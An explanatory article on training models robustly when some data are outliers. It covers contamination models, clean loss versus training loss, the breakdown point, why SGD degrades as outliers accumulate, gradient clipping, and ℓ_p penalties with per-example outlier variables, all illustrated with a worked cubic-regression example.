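# Robust training under label and input outliers: ℓ_p penalties, median-of-means and the growing outlier fraction

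## What counts as an outlier, and how is the damage measured?

Robust training means fitting a model to data when some of the data are wrong. For example, an annotator may pick the wrong category, a sensor may fail, or someone may plant false examples on purpose. Statisticians call such examples outliers and write ε for the outlier fraction, their share of the training set. Ordinary training weights all examples equally, so a few outliers with very large errors can move the model far from the one that the good examples alone would produce.

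Researchers limit the influence of outliers in several ways. Some replace the usual squared loss with one that penalizes large errors less, such as an ℓ_p penalty with p < 2. Others use median-of-means, which averages the data in blocks and takes the median of the block averages. Others drop or down-weight the examples that the current model fits worst. Comparing these methods requires a definition of an outlier and a measure of the damage outliers do. Training loss is a poor measure of that damage, though it is the obvious choice.

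### Training as an average

Training means choosing a model's adjustable numbers, its parameters w, so that its predictions miss the data by as little as possible. Each example i has a loss f_i(w) that grows with the size of the miss, and training looks for the w that minimises the average over all m examples:

F(w) = (1/m) · Σ f_i(w)

A small regression problem from *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Haddock, Ma and Rebrova, 2026) makes a good running example. It has 200 inputs x between −3 and 3, each with a target computed from the cubic p(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 0.2x² + 0.05x³. The model is a cubic with four unknown coefficients, which training has to recover from the points. The loss is half the squared residual, where the residual r is the observed target minus the prediction.

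Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this one example at a time. It picks an example at random, computes the gradient of that example's loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

w ← w − η · ∇f_i(w)

In the cubic problem, the step size η is 0.001, and each step changes the four coefficients by η · r · (1, x, x², x³). In practice, most people average the gradients over a small random group of examples, called a mini-batch, which makes the path less jumpy. Outliers remain a problem because one sufficiently large gradient can dominate its batch's average.

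Haddock and colleagues then corrupt a fraction ε of the points by adding to each target a random number with mean zero and variance 100. The true cubic only runs from about −3.7 to 2 over this range, so a typical corruption of around 10 moves a point far from the curve.

### Outliers, noise and rare examples

An outlier is an example whose label or input did not come from the process the model is meant to learn. The spoiled points above are label outliers, where x is right and y is wrong. In an input outlier, x is wrong, and the effect can be much larger. Suppose someone records an input of 3 as 30. The true cubic predicts about 1,186 at 30, but the recorded target is about 2, and the SGD step multiplies that residual by features as large as 30³ = 27,000. By comparison, a label error of 10 at the correct input gives a residual of 10 and a largest feature of 27.

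Ordinary noise differs from outliers. In a second version of the experiment, Haddock and colleagues add a small random error, with standard deviation 0.3, to every target. This error is part of the process that generates the data, has no preferred direction, and averages out with enough data.

Whether an example counts as an outlier depends on where it came from, not on how far it lies from the curve. About one in forty of the large corruptions is smaller than 0.3 and so falls within the range of the ordinary noise. A correct example can also look very odd because it is rare, such as the one mansion in a file of house prices, and throwing it away does harm. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for the case where the inputs are clean and only the targets may be wrong. The examples with the most extreme inputs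 then carry the most information about the true slope, and the paper's best estimator deliberately relies on them.

### Three models of contamination

A guarantee of robustness means little until one says what kind of corruption it covers.

Huber's model, named after the Swiss statistician Peter Huber, is a random mixture. Each example comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε:

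(1 − ε) · P + ε · Q

Q can be arbitrary and can corrupt inputs and labels together, but whoever chooses it does not see the sample. The number of outliers in a sample of n is random. It averages εn but can exceed that. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) contrasts this with the adversarial model.

Oblivious label corruption, as in the spoiled cubic, leaves the inputs alone and changes labels without regard to the inputs or the noise. In classification, the closest equivalent is symmetric label noise, which replaces labels with classes drawn uniformly at random. Some theorists, including Blanc and Valiant (2024) in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, call any adversary oblivious if it must commit to its corruptions before the sample is drawn, which makes Huber's model oblivious too. Regression papers usually use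 the narrower, labels-only sense.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) adopts a definition of adversarial corruption, or strong contamination, in which an adversary inspects the finished sample and replaces up to εn of the points with arbitrary ones. The adversary may also know the true model and the training algorithm.

This last model is the hardest to withstand, because an adversary who sees everything can always act like one who does not. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a proof of this kind for the problem of telling two distributions apart, in which the adaptive adversary, given a somewhat larger budget, edits the real sample until it resembles one from the oblivious model. The adversary can also do things that blind corruption cannot. With ε = 10% in the cubic problem, it can corrupt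 all of the roughly twenty points with x above 2.4, leaving no clean data in that range, whereas twenty random errors would have left clean points nearby everywhere.

Blanc and Valiant proved that, for a fixed type of alteration, an adaptive adversary, which sees the sample before altering it, has only a limited advantage over an oblivious one, which does not. Given an algorithm that works against the oblivious adversary, one can collect a polynomially larger sample, run the algorithm on a random subset of it, and do about as well against the adaptive adversary. The increase in sample size can be substantial. They cite a testing problem that takes n samples under oblivious contamination and at least about n^(4/3) under adaptive contamination.

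In regression, what the corruption may depend on matters a great deal. The table covers linear regression with normally distributed inputs and noise of standard deviation σ, following Diakonikolas and Kane and the 2026 regression paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues.

| Contamination | What it can change | What the choice can depend on | Error at fixed ε as data grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | inputs and labels | the true distribution, not the sample | levels off at about σε |
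| Oblivious labels | labels only | neither inputs nor noise | shrinks to zero, even with ε close to 1 |
| Adversarial | inputs and labels | everything, including the sample | cannot shrink to zero |

The favourable entry for oblivious labels deserves some suspicion, because Diakonikolas and colleagues themselves consider that model of quite limited practical use. People mislabel blurred or ambiguous pictures more often than clear ones, for example, so their mistakes depend on the input. For the intermediate case, where the inputs are clean but the wrong labels may depend on them, they found that the error can still go to zero in principle, but only at the logarithmic rate σε/√log(nε²/p), where p is the number of inputs per example. They also give formal evidence that no algorithm with a practical running time does better than σε.

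### Clean loss and the contamination curve

Let G be the set of good examples. The clean loss is the average over those alone:

F_G(w) = (1/|G|) · Σ f_i(w), summing over i in G

Haddock and colleagues aim to minimise F_G, not F. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) has the same target but divides by the total number of examples instead of the number of good ones. This doesn't change the best w, but it makes the reported value shrink as ε grows, even if the fit on each good example stays the same.

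Nobody can compute the clean loss on a naturally dirty dataset, because nobody knows which examples belong to G. Experimenters therefore start with clean data, corrupt a known share, and record which examples they corrupted.

Test loss is the average loss on fresh, uncorrupted examples. For a small model such as the cubic, it mostly moves together with the clean loss. A large neural network can memorise its whole training set, including the wrong labels. Its clean loss is then close to zero, but its predictions on new examples may still be bad, so only the test loss is informative.

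Plotting either quantity against ε gives a contamination curve. A flat curve means that adding outliers costs little.

The loss over all the training data, the number most training software prints, cannot play this role. Take the noiseless cubic again, but let every outlier have exactly 10 added to its target, with the outliers scattered evenly over x. The true cubic fits every good point perfectly and misses each outlier by 10, at a cost of ½ · 10² = 50, so its all-data loss is 50ε. Least squares, which minimises the all-data loss, lifts the whole curve by the average corruption, 10ε. That brings the all-data loss down to 50ε(1 − ε) and pushes the clean loss up from zero to 50ε². Leaving aside small sampling fluctuations, the figures are:

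| ε | All-data loss, true cubic | All-data loss, least squares | Clean loss, true cubic | Clean loss, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 30% | 15 | 10.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 20 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

The wrong curve has the lower all-data loss in every row, and by a growing margin. A robust fit should have a high loss on the outliers, so a supposedly robust method with a low average loss on heavily contaminated training data has probably fitted the contamination. Diakonikolas and Kane use the same point to distinguish their subject from agnostic learning, a related theory in which the learner tries to fit all the data as well as possible, including the bad examples.

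The last two columns are contamination curves, one flat at zero and one rising with the square of ε. Measured curves can come close to the flat one. Haddock and colleagues tested a filtered SGD on their original cubic problem, updating only on examples whose current loss was in the lowest fraction q of all losses. They ran 100 trials of 10,000 steps at each setting. With q near 1 − ε, the final clean loss was similar at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% outliers. Choosing that q requires knowing ε, which practitioners seldom do.

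In nearly every such plot, the number of good points falls as ε rises. With the total fixed at 200 points, 40% outliers leave only 120 good ones, so even a method that knew the outliers and deleted them would do a little worse on noisy data. A fair benchmark is that ideal method rather than a horizontal line.

### The breakdown point

A contamination curve depends on the particular corruption in the experiment. The breakdown point describes the worst case, as the smallest fraction of outliers that can make an estimator's error arbitrarily large. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give the finite-sample version as k/n, where n is the sample size and k is the smallest number of values that, if altered arbitrarily, can move the estimate without limit.

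The numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean and median of 6. Replacing the 8 with 1,000 raises the mean to 204.4 but leaves the median at 6. A single bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which is effectively zero in a large sample. Replacing the 7 with a large value as well still leaves the median at 6. The median can be moved arbitrarily far only if at least three of the five values are bad, or about half of the data in general.

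No estimator that shifts along with the data can tolerate corruption of half the values. Given an even number of values, we can make a corrupted dataset A by adding an arbitrarily large number λ to the second half, or a corrupted dataset B by subtracting λ from the first half instead. Each changes exactly half the data, and B is A with every value moved down by λ. The estimates for A and B therefore differ by λ, so at least one of them is λ/2 or more from the original estimate. Training methods have a similar limit when an adversary chooses the corruption, but they can tolerate more when the corruption is chosen without seeing the data.

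The condition about shifting matters because an estimator that always returns zero never breaks down but is useless. Davies and Gather also construct a sensible-looking regression estimator with a breakdown point of 1 by capping the least-squares slope at ±n. A breakdown point also doesn't measure how large the error is before it becomes unbounded. Least squares breaks down at one bad point in n, but its clean loss in the table above stays finite because each corruption there had a fixed size of 10.

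### Origins

Astronomers had long known that real measurement errors deviate from the normal distribution. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) credits John Tukey with apparently being the first to recognise, in a 1960 paper on contaminated distributions, how badly some standard procedures react to deviations almost too small to detect. Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992) then presented estimators between the mean and the median that are, in a defined sense, the most robust for contaminated normal data. Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 thesis and a 1971 paper, and David Donoho and Huber worked out the finite-sample version in the early 1980s. Huber later thought that some people had made too much of it. He considered it just as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to use a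 procedure with one below 5% without thinking.

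## Why does plain stochastic gradient descent get worse as outliers accumulate?

Under squared loss, an example's pull on the model is proportional to how badly the model misses it. For the loss f = ½r² and a model whose prediction is g, the gradient is

∇f = −r · ∇g

The step is proportional to the residual, with no upper limit. In the version of the cubic problem with ordinary noise, once the fitted curve is correct, a clean point has a residual of about 0.3 and a typical outlier has one of about 10. At the same x, the outlier produces a step about 33 times as large.

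Averaging over a mini-batch only partly reduces an outlier's influence, because the clean gradients have mixed signs near the solution and mostly cancel. For example, the gradient for the constant term of the cubic is minus the residual. In a batch of 128 with one outlier, the 127 clean residuals of about 0.3 add up to roughly 0.3 · √127 ≈ 3.4 in magnitude, while the outlier adds 10. The outlier therefore usually determines which way that coefficient moves, even though it is less than 1% of the batch.

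*Robust Training in High Dimensions via Block Coordinate Geometric Median Descent* (Acharya, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) describes how an adversary can stop training with one malicious gradient in each batch. If that gradient equals minus the sum of all the others, the average is exactly zero and the model never leaves its starting point. No linear rule for combining gradients can tolerate even one such gradient.

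### How many batches contain an outlier

If each example is an outlier with probability ε, a batch of b examples contains no outliers with probability (1 − ε)^b. With 1% outliers and batches of 128, this probability is 0.99^128 ≈ 0.28, so about 72% of batches contain at least one outlier.

| ε | Batches of 128 with an outlier | Average outliers per batch | Outlier noise ÷ ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
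| 0.1% | 12% | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 72% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 99.9% | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| 10% | almost 100% | 12.8 | 10.5 |
| 40% | almost 100% | 51.2 | 21 |

The last column is for the constant term of the cubic at the true solution. It divides the random scatter that the outliers (variance 100) add to the batch gradient by the scatter from the ordinary errors of 0.3, so the batch size cancels out. One outlier in a thousand is enough to match the scatter from the ordinary errors.

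When 5% of examples are outliers, almost every batch of 128 contains at least one, so SGD has almost no clean steps in which to recover. As the fraction rises further, the damage keeps growing because each batch contains more outliers. Smaller batches don't avoid the problem. With a batch size of one and ε = 1%, 99 steps in 100 are clean on average, but each step that draws an outlier uses its whole gradient instead of 1/128 of it.

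### Bias and variance

Outliers do two kinds of damage, and a model with a single parameter w shows both. Let every clean target be 0, so that the right answer is w = 0, and let SGD update on one target y at a time:

w ← w + η(y − w)

If every outlier has the target 10, w settles around 10ε, just as least squares shifted the cubic up by 10ε when every corruption was +10. This error is bias, so smaller steps, larger batches and more data of the same kind don't remove it.

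Now let the outlier targets be random, with mean zero and variance 100. Adding an error o to a target changes its loss from ½r² to

½(r + o)² = ½r² + r·o + ½o²

If o averages zero whatever the input, the middle term vanishes on average. The last term doesn't depend on the model. The best w is therefore still 0, but each SGD step contains one particular o, and those don't vanish. After many steps w hovers around 0 with a variance of

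100ε · η/(2 − η)

which is proportional to ε. At ε = 10% and η = 0.1, w is typically about 0.73 away from the right answer.

The usual remedies do reduce variance. Cutting η to 0.01 brings the typical error down to 0.22, and averaging b examples per step divides the variance by b. But a smaller η slows convergence. From a bad starting point, SGD takes about 7 steps to halve its distance to the answer at η = 0.1 and about 69 at η = 0.01.

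The corruptions have mean zero, but their average over a finite dataset is usually not exactly zero. With 200 targets and ε = 40%, they typically shift the overall average by √(0.4 · 100/200) ≈ 0.45, so even an exact least-squares fit has an error of about that size. Collecting more data shrinks this error, but running more steps on the same data does not.

### An experiment with outliers that average to zero

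Talak and colleagues tested the variance effect in linear regression. They generated 1,000 points, with each input coordinate uniform between 0 and 1 and the true coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. Every target had noise from N(0, 0.1), and outliers had an additional error from N(0, 5). They raised ε from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points and averaged five trials at each level. All methods took 10,000 steps of size 0.0007, and the stochastic ones used a batch size of one. They measured root-mean-square error on test data.

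Full gradient descent, which averages over all 1,000 points at every step, converged to the outlier-free answer. SGD did not converge, although it was minimising the same loss on the same data. Two adaptive versions of SGD, which shrink the step for examples with a high loss, did better than plain SGD. (A later section explains how they choose the shrinkage.)

The comparison is a bit unfair to SGD. Full gradient descent computed ten million example gradients, while SGD computed only ten thousand, or ten passes over the data. SGD also used the same fixed step size as every other method, though a smaller or decaying one would have reduced its jitter. The result therefore shows how zero-mean outliers affect SGD at an ordinary setting, which is enough to undermine one common definition of robustness, used by some theorists, that calls a loss noise-tolerant if contamination leaves its minimiser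 unchanged. Talak and colleagues point out that squared loss meets this definition for zero-mean outliers of any severity.

Their variance formula describes the scatter that the outliers add to a single SGD step. Write h_i for the extra gradient that the corruption of example i contributes, and suppose the h_i average to zero over the outliers. The variance of the step is then

3η² · ε · (average of ‖h_i‖² over the outliers)

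The scatter grows in proportion to the outlier fraction and with the square of the outliers' size, so doubling every label error quadruples it. In the adaptive versions, a weight u_i between 0 and 1 multiplies each example's gradient, and the formula becomes

3η² · ε · (average of u_i² · ‖h_i‖² over the outliers)

Because the weight enters squared, giving an outlier a weight of 0.1 cuts its contribution a hundredfold.

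Talak and colleagues state these as equalities, but their proof supports a weaker claim, because the factor 3 comes from an upper bound that assumes each h_i is at least as large as the clean gradient of the same example. The formula also gives zero at ε = 0, whereas SGD still fluctuates on clean but noisy data. The formula is best read as an upper bound on the variance due to outliers.

Their convergence condition for plain SGD implies that, with zero-mean outliers, once the outlier term dominates, the largest step size that still reaches a given accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/ε, and the number of steps grows in proportion to ε. Ten times as many outliers of the same size then require about ten times as many training steps.

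### Clipping the gradient

The obvious fix is to cap the step. Gradient clipping does this with a threshold c, replacing a gradient g by

clip(g) = min(1, c/‖g‖) · g

which leaves short gradients alone and shortens long ones to length c. Normalised SGD goes further and gives every step the same length. Clipping matters most under heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are so common that the variance may be infinite. Plain SGD can diverge there while clipped SGD converges, a result that *To Clip or not to Clip* (2024) credits to earlier work by Zhang and colleagues.

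Clipping or normalising the batch gradient multiplies it by a positive number, so its direction stays the same. Suppose that early in training 127 clean examples each have a gradient of +1 and one outlier has −500. The batch average is (127 − 500)/128 ≈ −2.9. Clipping it at 1 or normalising it gives −1, so the model still moves the wrong way, only less far. Clipping each example's gradient at 1 before averaging gives (127 − 1)/128 ≈ +0.98, close to the clean gradient of +1.

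*Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) shows that the order of clipping and averaging also mattered when training AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. Test accuracy was 58.0% for plain SGD, 58.8% for clipping the batch average and 64.6% for clipping each example's gradient before averaging. Only about 0.13% of batch gradients exceeded the batch threshold, and other thresholds did no better. Per-example clipping shortened about 11 of the 64 gradients in a typical batch.

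Nobody had corrupted the data on purpose, so some of those 11 were presumably difficult examples with correct labels. Training with per-example clipping also took about a third longer, and on the language model GPT-2 the extra time outweighed the gain.

Per-example clipping still leaves some bias. In the one-parameter model with outliers at 10 and a threshold of 1, each outlier pulls up with force 1 and each clean point pulls down with force w, so the total pulls balance at w = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 10%, w is 0.11, compared with 1 for plain SGD. At ε = 40%, it is 0.67, compared with 4. Clipping makes the bias much smaller, but the bias still grows with ε.

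The threshold is the awkward part, since one that is too high lets outliers through and one that is too low slows training. Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, set it at a quantile of the clean gradients' lengths, so that it adjusts as training proceeds. They assume that each gradient is corrupt with probability ε < ½, and that the corruption may depend on the current parameters. For a smooth, strongly convex loss (a bowl with a single minimum), a quantile of 1 − ε and a small enough step, they prove that the root-mean-square distance to the right answer is eventually at most

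6 · B · ε^(1 − 1/q) / κ

B bounds the size of the clean gradient noise, q ≥ 2 is the number of finite moments of that noise, and κ measures how much of the loss function's curvature remains under contamination.

A rough calculation gives the exponent 1 − 1/q. Only a share ε of clean gradients exceeds the threshold, so by Markov's inequality the threshold is at most about B · ε^(−1/q) near the minimum. An outlier arrives with probability ε and contributes a gradient no larger than the threshold, so the average contribution from outliers is at most about ε · B · ε^(−1/q) = B · ε^(1 − 1/q). With q = 2 the bound grows like √ε, so going from 1% to 4% outliers roughly doubles it.

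No method can improve on this dependence on ε under the same assumptions, and a smaller step size cannot remove the error. The guarantee requires κ > 0, which fails when ε is too large for the problem. The bound is also weak for large models, because B generally grows like the square root of the number of parameters.

In practice nobody can tell which gradients are clean, so Merad and Gaïffas estimate the quantile from a buffer of recent gradient lengths, outliers included. They advise keeping the quantile below about 1 − 2ε, which again requires a guess at ε. On linear regression with 128 parameters, this version was fast and accurate, while fixed thresholds were slow when training started far from the true parameters. On logistic regression, no method got close to the true parameters. With small neural networks and 2% outliers, plain SGD was not robust, and fixed thresholds were slower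 and sometimes failed to converge.

People who train large models clip gradients mainly to survive sudden loss spikes. *AdaGC* (2025) traces these spikes in language-model training to abnormally large gradients that enter the optimizer's running averages, and recommends clipping each block of parameters against its own recent history. Wrong labels are a different problem. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes OPAL, a system that revises the optimizer during training, and tests it by inserting four stretches of random images and labels into the CIFAR-10 image data. The first two stretches lowered OPAL's test accuracy by 50 and 66 points, about as much as they did for ordinary optimizers. OPAL tried clipping, then wrote a rule that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean batches.

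A mislabelled example need not have an unusually large gradient, and clipping does nothing to gradients below the threshold. Even when clipping shrinks an example's gradient, the example may still have too much influence. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) reports a 2020 analysis by Menon and colleagues, which found that clipping a linear classifier's parameter gradients is equivalent to changing its loss to one that still lets outliers affect the fit. With squared loss, for example, clipping each example's gradient turns the parabola into a straight line beyond the threshold, so even an extreme outlier keeps a constant influence on the fit. Menon and colleagues recommend clipping the gradient with respect to the predicted probability instead, which makes the loss nearly flat for examples that the classifier gets badly wrong.

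## What does an ℓ_p penalty do to a data point that does not fit?

An ℓ_p penalty is a term proportional to |z|^p for some quantity z. The exponent p determines how fast the penalty grows with |z|, and the choice of z determines whether the penalty helps with outliers at all. Researchers apply the penalty to the residual, an extra "outlier variable" attached to each example, the weights that some training methods give to examples, the probabilities that a classifier outputs, or the model's parameters.

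The most familiar ℓ_p penalties apply to the parameters. Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss (p = 2), and the lasso adds the sum of their absolute values (p = 1). Both help against overfitting, but neither protects against outliers, because the penalty leaves the residual term unchanged and an outlier's pull still has no upper limit. For example, fitting a single constant w to the earlier numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 by minimising the average of ½(y − w)² plus ½w² gives half the mean, which is 3. Replacing the 8 with 1,000 moves the answer to 102.2, and replacing it with 1,000,000 moves it to about 100,002. The lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the mean, which is no better, and She, Wang and Shen (2021), in *Gaining Outlier Resistance with Progressive Quantiles*, point out that one bad observation can break the lasso.

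### A penalty on the residual

Now replace the squared loss with |r|^p. The size of its slope, which is the influence of the example, is

p · |r|^(p−1)

The table gives this influence at four residuals. Its last column compares a typical outlier in the noisy cubic problem (residual 10) with a typical clean point (residual 0.3).

| p | r = 0.01 | r = 0.3 | r = 10 | r = 100 | Outlier's pull ÷ clean point's |
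|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 20 | 200 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 4.7 | 15 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

With p = 1, the absolute error, each of the 127 clean points in the batch of 128 pulls the constant term up or down with force 1. Their pulls leave a random sum of about √127 ≈ 11, and the one outlier adds 1. Under squared loss, the clean points' sum was 3.4 and the outlier added 10.

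Values of p between 1 and 2 give partial protection. *Robust Subspace-Constrained Quadratic Models for Low-Dimensional Structure Learning* (2026) finds that when one data point shifts slightly, the fit moves by an amount that scales with |r|^(p−2), where r is the point's residual. At p = 1.5, a small shift in a point with a residual of 10 moves the fit only about a sixth as far as the same shift in a point with a residual of 0.3. A point's total pull still grows without limit as its residual grows, so a sufficiently extreme outlier can move the fit arbitrarily far.

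Lower values of p cause problems when the residual is close to zero. Under absolute error, a point pulls equally hard whether the model misses it by a little or a lot, so SGD with a fixed step keeps jittering around the solution. Under p = 0.5, the pull goes to infinity as the residual shrinks, reaching 50 at r = 0.0001, and a fixed step overshoots the target. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, also notes that absolute error is typically less efficient than squared error when the noise is normal. For a single constant, the median then needs about 57% more data than the mean to reach the same precision.

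Limiting the residual's influence is also not enough by itself, because the gradient multiplies that influence by ∇g, which depends on the input. Suppose the model is y = wx, the inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 30, and every true target is 0, so the correct slope is 0, but the last target is recorded as 60.

| Loss | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Squared (p = 2) | 1.94 |
| Absolute (p = 1) | 2 |
| p = 0.5 | 0 |

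Absolute error does slightly worse than least squares here. The outlier pulls the slope with force 30, while the four clean points together pull back with only 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the line goes exactly through the outlier.

Flores and Briceño-Arias (2013), in *Regularization of ℓ_1 minimization for dealing with outliers and noise*, analyse when wrong labels alone can move the absolute-error fit arbitrarily far. A change in the parameters changes the predictions, and the sizes of these changes can be summed over all examples. The fit withstands k bad labels, however large, if no k examples account for half or more of this total for any direction of parameter change. In the slope problem, the example at x = 30 accounts for 30/40 of the total, so a bad label on that example is enough to break the fit. When the model is a single constant, all examples count equally and the limit is half the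 data, as for the median. If an adversary can also change the inputs, the breakdown point is zero.

At p = 0.5, the bad point does not affect the best fit. The total loss is √60 ≈ 7.7 at slope 0 and about 8.7 at slope 2, and making the wrong target larger raises both by the same factor, so slope 0 always has the lower loss. But slope 2 is still a local minimum, because for p below 1 the loss curve has a sharp dip wherever the line passes exactly through a point. Gradient descent with small steps goes to 0 from any positive start below about 1.1, and to 2 from any start above that. Starting from the least-squares slope of 1.94, a natural choice, therefore leads to the wrong slope.

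### An outlier variable for each example

Another approach keeps the squared loss and gives every example its own adjustable number o, the outlier variable, which can account for part of the residual. For each example the cost becomes

½(r − o)² + λ|o|^p

and training minimises the sum over the parameters and all the outlier variables together. Without the penalty every o would equal its r and the model would learn nothing. With it, o should be zero for most examples and large for a few, and λ sets how expensive it is to declare a point an outlier.

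For a given model, each o has its own small minimisation problem. Solving it leaves a cost that depends on r alone, and that cost is the loss on which the model is really training. Its slope is r − o, the part of the residual that the outlier variable hasn't absorbed. (The best o also changes with r, but at a minimum a small change in o has no first-order effect on the cost.)

For p = 2, setting the derivative with respect to o to zero gives o = r/(1 + 2λ). Substituting this back gives the loss

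λr²/(1 + 2λ)

which is the squared loss times a constant. Every example shrinks by the same factor, so the fitted model is exactly the least-squares one and there is no robustness at all.

For p = 1, the best o is zero when |r| ≤ λ. Beyond that, o moves toward r but stops λ short of it, a rule known as soft thresholding. The resulting loss is

½r² if |r| ≤ λ, and λ|r| − ½λ² otherwise

This is the Huber loss, a parabola with straight sides. Its slope is the residual clipped to the range from −λ to λ.

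For p = 0, the penalty costs λ whenever o is not zero, whatever its size. So there are only two sensible choices. Leaving o at zero costs ½r², and setting o = r costs λ. The cheaper of them gives the truncated square

min(½r², λ)

A point with |r| below √(2λ) counts in full and a point beyond that has no influence.

For p = 0.5 and positive r, a non-zero o has to satisfy r − o = λ/(2√o). *Revisiting L_q (0 ≤ q < 1) Norm Regularized Optimization* (2023) gives exact formulas for when such an o achieves a lower objective than o = 0. At λ = 1, o stays at 0 until the residual reaches 1.5, then jumps to 1. The slope of the loss therefore drops from 1.5 to 0.5, and it keeps shrinking as the residual grows.

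With r = 10 and λ = 1 the four cases come out as follows.

| p | Outlier variable o | Remaining gradient r − o | Loss | Remaining gradient at r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9.84 | 0.16 | 3.15 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For p = 0.5, the last column matches the influence of applying the penalty λ|r|^p directly to the residual. In general, an outlier variable with p ≤ 1 has the same effect as this direct penalty when the residual is far from zero. Close to zero, the loss is exactly the squared loss, so a clean point with a residual of 0.3 keeps its full gradient of 0.3 for p = 1, 0.5 and 0. This avoids the infinite slope that the direct penalty has at zero when 0 < p < 1.

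SGD can run without storing the outlier variables, because each step can compute o from the current residual r and use r − o in place of r.

### The link between sparse penalties and robust losses

Statisticians had developed many penalties that favour sparse solutions, in which most entries are zero, to pick out the few inputs that matter. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) applied such penalties to the outlier variables. Others had already used the model with one extra variable per example and noticed the link between p = 1 and the Huber loss. The paper extended this link to any rule that sets o by shrinking r toward zero, showing that the fit satisfies the equations of a robust loss whose influence is r − o. Conversely, a robust loss that levels off for large residuals corresponds to a sparse penalty, and the non-zero entries of o give a list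 of suspected outliers.

*Sparse and Robust Linear Regression* (Katayama and Fujisawa, 2015) gives further pairs of penalties and losses. For example, SCAD, a penalty that starts like ℓ_1 and levels off, corresponds to a loss that Hampel had proposed. *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) lists these forms beside an equivalent one in which every example has a weight. At r = 10 and λ = 1, for instance, squared loss with a weight of 0.1 has a gradient of 1, the same as the Huber loss.

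She and colleagues extended the result beyond regression. Suppose the loss is a sum over examples and can reach zero on each of them. Adding an outlier variable to each prediction, with an ℓ_0 penalty τ, then gives the same best models as capping each example's loss at τ. Allowing at most q non-zero outlier variables instead gives the same best models as minimising the trimmed loss, which leaves out the q largest losses. These equivalences hold for global minima, and an algorithm that stops at a local minimum can give different answers in the two forms.

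### Convexity against rejection

The slope of a convex loss never falls as the residual grows, so the worst-fitting point always pulls on the fit at least as hard as any other. A loss that ignores such a point completely must have a slope that returns to zero, so it can't be convex. Flores and Briceño-Arias call absolute error the border case because its influence is bounded and the problem is still convex. The Huber loss also has both properties.

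She and Owen tested how much this matters on an artificial dataset of 75 points that statisticians use as a hard case. The first ten points are outliers with extreme inputs, and the next four have extreme inputs but correct targets. The true outlier variables are 10 for the first ten points and zero for the rest. With an ℓ_1 penalty, the method's estimates were zero for all ten outliers and between −7.6 and −9.7 for the four good points with extreme inputs. The outliers had pulled the fit so close to themselves that they looked normal (masking) and the four good points looked wrong (swamping). No value of λ fixed this. Hard thresholding, the rule that goes with p = 0, found exactly the ten outliers, with estimates between 9.7 and 10.8.

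They also ran simulations with 1,000 points, 200 of them outliers at a single extreme input. Hard thresholding missed 0.4% of the outliers, while the MM-estimator, a standard robust regression method, missed 57.1%. But hard thresholding wrongly flagged 2.2% of the good points, against 1.2% for the MM-estimator. The experiment dates from 2010 and used linear models with at most 50 inputs.

She and Owen conclude that the ℓ_1 version "fails to deliver a robust estimator". Yet *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ_1-penalized Huber's M-estimator* (2019) proves that the Huber loss, with an ℓ_1 penalty on the parameters, is optimal up to logarithmic factors when an adversary corrupts a share ε of the labels. The error is about √(s/n) + ε, where s is the number of inputs that matter and n is the number of examples. The results are compatible because the proof assumes normally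 distributed inputs, which rarely include anything as extreme as the point at x = 30 in the slope problem. Without extreme inputs, a bounded influence is enough. The Huber loss is therefore a reasonable choice for wrong labels on well-behaved inputs, but a poor one for wrong labels on extreme inputs.

Losses that reject outliers are harder to train. The usual algorithm alternates between two steps: it sets the outlier variables from the current residuals, then refits the model by least squares with those variables subtracted from the targets. Neither step can raise the total cost, so the procedure settles, but it may settle on a bad fit. In the slope problem with p = 0 and λ = 8, the algorithm discards any point with a residual above 4. If it starts from the least-squares slope of 1.94, the residuals are 1.9, 3.9, 5.8 and 7.7 for the good points and 1.9 for the outlier. It therefore discards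 the good points at x = 3 and x = 4, keeps the outlier, refits to a slope of 1.99 and stops. If it starts from a slope of 0, it discards only the outlier and stays at 0.

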